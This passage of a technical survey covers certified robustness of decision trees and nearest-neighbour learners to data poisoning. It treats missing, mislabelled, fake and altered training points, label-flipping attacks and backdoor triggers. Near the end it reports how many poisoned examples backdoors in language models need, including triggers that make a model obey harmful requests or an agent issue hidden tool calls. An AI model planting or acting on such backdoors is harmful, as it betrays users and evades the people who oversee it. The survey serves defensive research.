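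Some of the most doubtful failures to certify would have been easy to check. On Drug Consumption, Meyer and colleagues certified 94.5% of inputs at depth 1 but only 8.5% at depth 3, when up to 0.1% of the labels (about one of 1,262) could be wrong. Training a small tree for each label that might be wrong would have shown exactly what share of the predictions one error can change. That share is probably far below the 91.5% left uncertified at depth 3.

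*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) summarises Antidote's results by saying that at depth 4, four poisoned samples are often enough to reduce the accuracy guarantees to zero. Readers can easily take this to mean that the model is weak, but the guarantee can be zero even when four samples could hardly affect the tree's predictions. The summary also doesn't fit the larger datasets, since even the merged version certified 15 black-and-white digits at depth 4 with n = 64. The paper proposes a different learner, which adds random noise while it builds the tree so that no single training point has much influence. This gives a bound on the tree's expected accuracy under poisoning, but no proof about any particular prediction.

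### A test that could rank the representations

The tree and nearest-neighbour studies can't show whether dataset-budget pairs or label counts are the better representation. Both use Iris and MNIST, but their training sets differ, and the tree study uses only the ones and sevens from MNIST, while the nearest-neighbour study uses all ten digits. The learners also differ in stability. So if Antidote certifies 52% of its digits and Li and colleagues certify 75% of theirs, the difference may be unrelated to how either tool represents a set of datasets.

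A fair test would use the same learner, training set, inputs and budget for every representation. Decision trees would distinguish the representations better than nearest neighbours with a fixed K, where both lead to the same condition on the votes. The test could compare merged pairs, separate pairs, and an analysis that counts the points of each class on each side of a split, with and without the more exact score ranges.

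Iris is small enough to find every robust prediction exactly, by training on each possible dataset. With 120 training points there are 7,261 possible datasets at n = 2 and 288,101 at n = 3, and a shallow tree trains very quickly on so few points. Each method's score would be the share of the robust predictions that it certified, reported alongside its time and memory. Enumeration would also be feasible for the breast cancer data, which has 104,197 possible datasets at n = 2.

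On larger data, the test would need a good search for counterexamples to classify each prediction as certified, falsified or unknown. Sosnin and colleagues' solver already produces attacks and bounds for linear models. For trees, a starting point is Timber, Calzavara and colleagues' attack on training labels. A simple greedy attack flips each label in turn, trains a new tree, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats. With 5,000 training points and 500 flips, this can require training 2.5 million trees. Timber makes each trial faster by retraining only the part of the tree below the first split that the flip changes.

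Timber flips training labels to lower a tree's overall accuracy. For this purpose, it would have to remove points instead and target a single prediction, for example by reducing the winning class's lead in the leaf that the input reaches. Targeting one prediction should make the search faster, because only the splits on the input's path would need retraining.

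## Whether removing points models the attacks that matter

A proof over the removal family protects only against an attacker who adds points to the training set. Drews and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to crowdsourced data and online repositories, where outsiders can contribute examples. They cite one attack that adds malicious samples to a malware detector's training data so that the detector lets malware through, and another that adds a few images to a face-recognition system's training data so that an intruder can get past the system. The removal family is also convenient because it is finite and its datasets contain only points the trainer already holds. But it leaves out attackers who edit existing records, change labels or suppress data, and Drews and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers study attackers who modify points.

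### Missing, mislabelled and fake points

Meyer and colleagues treat removal as one of three basic families. They were concerned with biased data as well as deliberate attacks, for example a survey that skips low-income neighbourhoods, or managers who consistently give women lower scores. Each family contains T and the datasets that might have existed without the error:

- **Missing points.** Up to m points are absent from T, so the family contains every dataset made by adding up to m points with any features and any label.
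- **Wrong labels.** Up to l labels are incorrect, so the family contains every dataset made by changing up to l labels.
- **Fake points.** Up to k points do not belong in T, so the family is Δk(T).

The user can limit the changes in each family of datasets to a subgroup. Meyer and colleagues give an example with nine job applicants, whose test scores are 0 to 3 and 5 to 9. The employer accepted those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9 and rejected the rest. If at most one label is wrong, there are ten possible datasets, including the original. If the only possible error is that one Black applicant was wrongly rejected, there are three, because only two of the rejected applicants are Black, those who scored 1 and 8.

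The families can also be combined, and the order matters. Suppose the data may lack one woman with a positive label, and one woman's label may be wrong. Adding a woman and then changing her label gives a dataset with an extra woman whose label is negative. Changing a label first and then adding a woman can't produce this dataset, because the added woman must have a positive label. Meyer and colleagues prove that adding points, then changing labels, then removing points gives every dataset that any other order could give.

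### Bounding an infinite family with counts

If test scores can take any real value, there are infinitely many ways to add one applicant. But the tree learner uses only the number of points of each class on each side of a split. Of the nine applicants, four were accepted and five were rejected. One more applicant either leaves these counts unchanged or raises one of them, so the infinitely many possible datasets have only three possible pairs of label counts. New points also can't introduce new splits, because Meyer and colleagues' learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of predicates.

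To bound the share of class i in general, let c be the number of points with label i. If a new points have this label and b have other labels, the share becomes

(c + a) / (|T| + a + b), where a + b ≤ m.

Raising a never lowers the share, and raising b never increases it. The minimum therefore comes from adding m points of other classes, and the maximum from adding m points of class i:

[c / (|T| + m), (c + m) / (|T| + m)].

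Changing labels leaves the total at |T|, so only the numerator varies. The minimum comes from relabelling l points of class i, or all of them if there are fewer, and the maximum from relabelling l points of other classes as i:

[(c − min(l, c)) / |T|, (c + min(l, |T| − c)) / |T|].

For the nine applicants, these formulas and the one for removal give the following bounds on the share accepted:

| Possible error | Share accepted |
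|---|---|
| One fake point | [3/8, 4/8] |
| One missing point | [4/10, 5/10] |
| One wrong label | [3/9, 5/9] |
| One of each | [2/9, 6/9] |

Meyer and colleagues give [4/10, 6/10] for one missing point and [4/9, 6/9] for one wrong label, but neither interval matches their formulas for the share accepted. The interval [4/9, 6/9] is correct for the share rejected, while [4/10, 6/10] combines the lower bound for the share accepted with the upper bound for the share rejected.

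The bounds are exact for each basic family, but they can be loose when families are combined. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset has two points of class 0 and five of class 1. Two points may be missing and two labels may be wrong, but only one of the class 0 points can be relabelled. The formula gives a minimum share of 0 for class 0, but the true minimum is 1/9.

The rest of the analysis works as in Antidote and has the same weakness when it compares splits. Meyer and colleagues state that if one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected, their tool keeps only the split score ≤ 3 and certifies that a new applicant with a score of 7 is accepted. But their printed formula gives score ≤ 3 a cost between 0 and 4, so the tool would also have to keep score ≤ 7, whose lowest possible cost is about 2.6. That second split groups the new applicant with three accepted and four rejected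 applicants, one of whom may have the wrong label, so the tool would return "unknown". The prediction is nevertheless robust, because score ≤ 3 is the best split on all three possible datasets.

### Certified rates by type of error

The table shows the share of test inputs that Meyer and colleagues certified when the possible errors amounted to 0.4% of the training set. In the last column, half of these errors are missing points and half are wrong labels.

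| Dataset | Missing points | Wrong labels | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 94.5% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| COMPAS | 45.3% | 20.6% | 41.6% |
| Adult Income | 60.9% | 34.8% | 49.0% |
| Ones and sevens | 88% | 70% | 87% |

Wrong labels are harder to certify against than missing points because each one takes a point from one class and adds it to another. On Drug Consumption at 1%, for example, the tool certified 85.1% of inputs against missing points but only 7.1% against wrong labels. Yet the missing-point family can be infinite, while the wrong-label family is always finite, so the size of a family does not reliably indicate how hard it is to certify.

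Restricting the errors to a subgroup raises the certified share. When only Black people with positive labels in COMPAS could be mislabelled, the share at 0.4% rose from 20.6% to 50.5%. On Adult Income, restricting the errors to women with negative labels raised it from 34.8% to 71.0%.

The choice of subgroup also affects whose predictions the tool can certify. When only Black people with positive labels in COMPAS could be mislabelled, it certified about half the inputs in every demographic group at 0.4%. From 1.1% to at least 10.8%, it certified 32.9% of White people's predictions and none of Black people's. When only White people with negative labels could be mislabelled, the gap nearly disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate. Either restriction could describe unequal policing, the first as too many recorded offences among Black people and the second as too few among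 White people. Meyer and colleagues don't claim to know which assumption is correct, and they warn that a proof may not apply to the real data if the user describes the bias wrongly.

On Adult Income, where any label could be wrong, the differences were smaller. The rate for Black men was about five percentage points below the rates for the other groups. At higher error levels, the rate for White women was also about five points below those for White men and Black women.

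### Altered points

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) assumes an attacker who manipulates existing training samples, so the poisoned dataset is the same size as the clean one. The removal family doesn't cover this attack, because removing an altered point doesn't restore the original.

The nine applicants show how this can affect a prediction. With a single split, the tree accepts a new applicant who scored 7. This prediction is robust to any two removals, because the best split always separates the scores up to 3 from the rest, and the right side keeps at least two accepted applicants and at most one rejected. But suppose the labels of the applicants who scored 7 and 9 should both be "rejected". With the correct labels, score ≤ 3 is still the best split, but the right side now has three rejected applicants and two accepted, so the tree rejects the new applicant.

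Meyer and colleagues note that changing a label has the same effect as removing a point and inserting one with the new label. The same is true of any alteration, so a proof that allows for r missing points and r fake points also covers r altered points. Their certificates for up to 65 missing and 65 fake points on the ones and sevens therefore also guarantee 68% of predictions against up to 65 altered images. An arbitrary new point has a limited effect on a tree because it adds only 1 to a count, whereas gradient training needs clipping to limit the effect.

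This broader guarantee is harder to prove. On COMPAS, the tool certified 71.5% of inputs when 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, but 52.9% when 0.1% of the points could be missing and another 0.1% fake. (The paper's text gives 50.5% instead of 52.9%, but its table lists 50.5% for missing points combined with wrong labels.) A trainer who has good reason to trust the features is therefore better off using the wrong-label family.

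### Inputs that carry a trigger

A backdoor attack involves two inputs, one with the trigger and one without, while n-poisoning robustness concerns one input at a time and can be checked on the input with the trigger. Suppose an attacker has added 50 face images with a small patch, all labelled "authorised", and then presents a new face with the same patch. If the backdoor works, the model trained on T labels the new face "authorised" and a model trained on the clean data would not. When n is at least 50, the removal family includes the clean data, so a sound tool can't certify the prediction. If the tool does certify it, the planted images didn't cause the label.

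A certificate for the same face without the patch doesn't provide this protection, so a high certified rate on ordinary test images doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. The trainer has to run the tool on each input as it arrives, including any that carry a trigger.

Even a certificate for the patched face does not show that its label is correct. The patch might also cause a model trained on clean data to misclassify the face, for instance by hiding an important feature. Models trained on any dataset in the family would then give the same wrong label, and the tool could certify it.

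To close this gap, a proof has to compare the clean model's prediction on the original input with the poisoned model's prediction on the altered one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) defines robustness this way. Its attacker can alter training points and the test input, but can't insert or delete training points. The framework sets separate limits on the number of altered training points, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that exceed the limit on changes to the test input.

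This method also changes the learner. It trains on random samples of the data, adds noise to the features, labels and test input, and predicts the class with the highest average probability. It then bounds the f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the noisy data with and without the attacker's changes. This bound limits how much the attacker can change the average probabilities. The certificate therefore applies to this noisy learner, not to an ordinary decision tree.

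Li and colleagues' fairness tool for nearest-neighbour learners combines the two kinds of change by allowing for up to n wrong labels and letting each numerical attribute of the input shift slightly. For each training point, it computes the smallest and largest possible distance to the shifted input, then considers every point that could be among the nearest neighbours. The tool would cover a trigger made of small enough shifts, but not a large patch.

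### Attacks on labels

An attacker may be able to influence labels without changing anything else. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of someone who sets up a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail to mislead a filter that learns from user reports.

With q classes, each wrong label could have q − 1 correct values, so there are C(|T|, i) × (q − 1)ⁱ ways to correct i labels. For 13 points and up to two errors, this gives 92 datasets with two classes, the same number as for removing up to two points, but 6,436 with ten classes. Li and colleagues point out that label errors are simpler in one respect, because they don't move any points. For a fixed K, the same neighbours vote, and only their votes can change.

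*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines robustness as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof turns a graph into a training set with one point for each vertex and one for each edge. The robustness then equals the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, and finding that set is a classic hard problem.

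The hardness also applies to removals under this definition. If a classifier gets some points wrong, either relabelling or removing those points leaves a dataset that it fits fully, so the smallest number of points that must be changed is the same in both cases.

The exact number is hard to compute, so the paper bounds it from both sides. For the lower bound, it divides the training set into small parts, finds the exact number for each with a mixed-integer program, and adds the results. Any classifier that gives the test input the attacker's label must make at least the minimum number of errors in every part, so the sum can't exceed the exact number for the full set. For the upper bound, the paper adds many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, trains a classifier, and counts the original training points it misclassifies.

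The two bounds are often far apart. On Census Income, which has 80,136 training points, the lower bound averages about 87 and the upper bound about 2,542. On four of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound rounds to zero. The upper bound can still show that a prediction is fragile. In one example, changing two labels among more than a thousand handwritten digits makes a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4.

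These figures don't show how many label changes it would take to alter a particular trained model, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, not that training would produce it. When the paper changed the labels identified by its upper bound and retrained, the test input received the attacker's label in 17% of cases on the handwritten digits, 33% on Census Income and almost all cases on several text datasets. The label count also includes points that no linear classifier could fit even without an attack, so noisy data can appear more robust than it is.

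Timber shows how much label changes can damage decision trees. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and may flip up to k labels to lower overall accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on random forests, which combine the votes of several trees, with 10% of the labels flipped. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

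| Dataset | Clean data | After the attack | With relabelling | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The last two columns show two defences. One changes a point's label when most of its nearest neighbours have a different one, and the other takes a vote among models trained on small parts of the data. Both helped on every dataset, but they brought performance close to its original level only on Breast Cancer, where a single split already separates the classes well. At a budget of 1%, Meyer and colleagues certified only 3% of COMPAS predictions against wrong labels. The budget here is 10%, so current proofs for trees offer little protection against an attack of this size.

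### Choosing the budget

The budget n should be at least the number of points an attacker could have planted, but experiments on real attacks usually measure how many poisoned points an attack needs to work.

For language models, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend little on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found that pretraining backdoors needed about 250 documents at every model size, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

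*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned data showed no steady relationship with success, but the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

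The required number therefore varies with the attack, from about 250 to about 1,000 in these two studies. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and suggest that more complex ones may need more data. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, so the number may depend on when the poison appears in training.

The poisoned share of the training data can still matter in other settings. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of backdoors learned by training with squared error. In that model, a larger share strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one, and it always worsens performance on the ordinary task.

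The simple learners that certification tools handle also differ in how the number of points an attacker needs grows with the amount of clean data. In K-nearest neighbours with a fixed K, an attacker who places K points right next to an input controls its label, however much clean data there is. In a tree of fixed depth, doubling the clean data roughly doubles the majority in each leaf, so the attacker needs about twice as many points to overturn it. It is therefore natural to measure an attack as a fixed number of points for nearest neighbours and as a share of the training set for shallow trees.

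An attacker's access determines how many points they can plant. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. This is far more than 250 documents, so a budget based on the smallest successful attack would be too low. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research usually limits poisoned data to 5%, assuming the attacker is an outsider who must avoid notice. A malicious model builder could poison the entire training set, which no useful removal budget would cover.

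For most trainers, the best evidence for choosing n is a record of where the data came from. If no account can submit more than 20 examples and the trainer is confident that an attacker controls at most three accounts, n = 60 covers everything the attacker could have inserted. If those accounts can also edit other people's examples, the trainer needs a separate limit on edits and a proof that covers edited examples.
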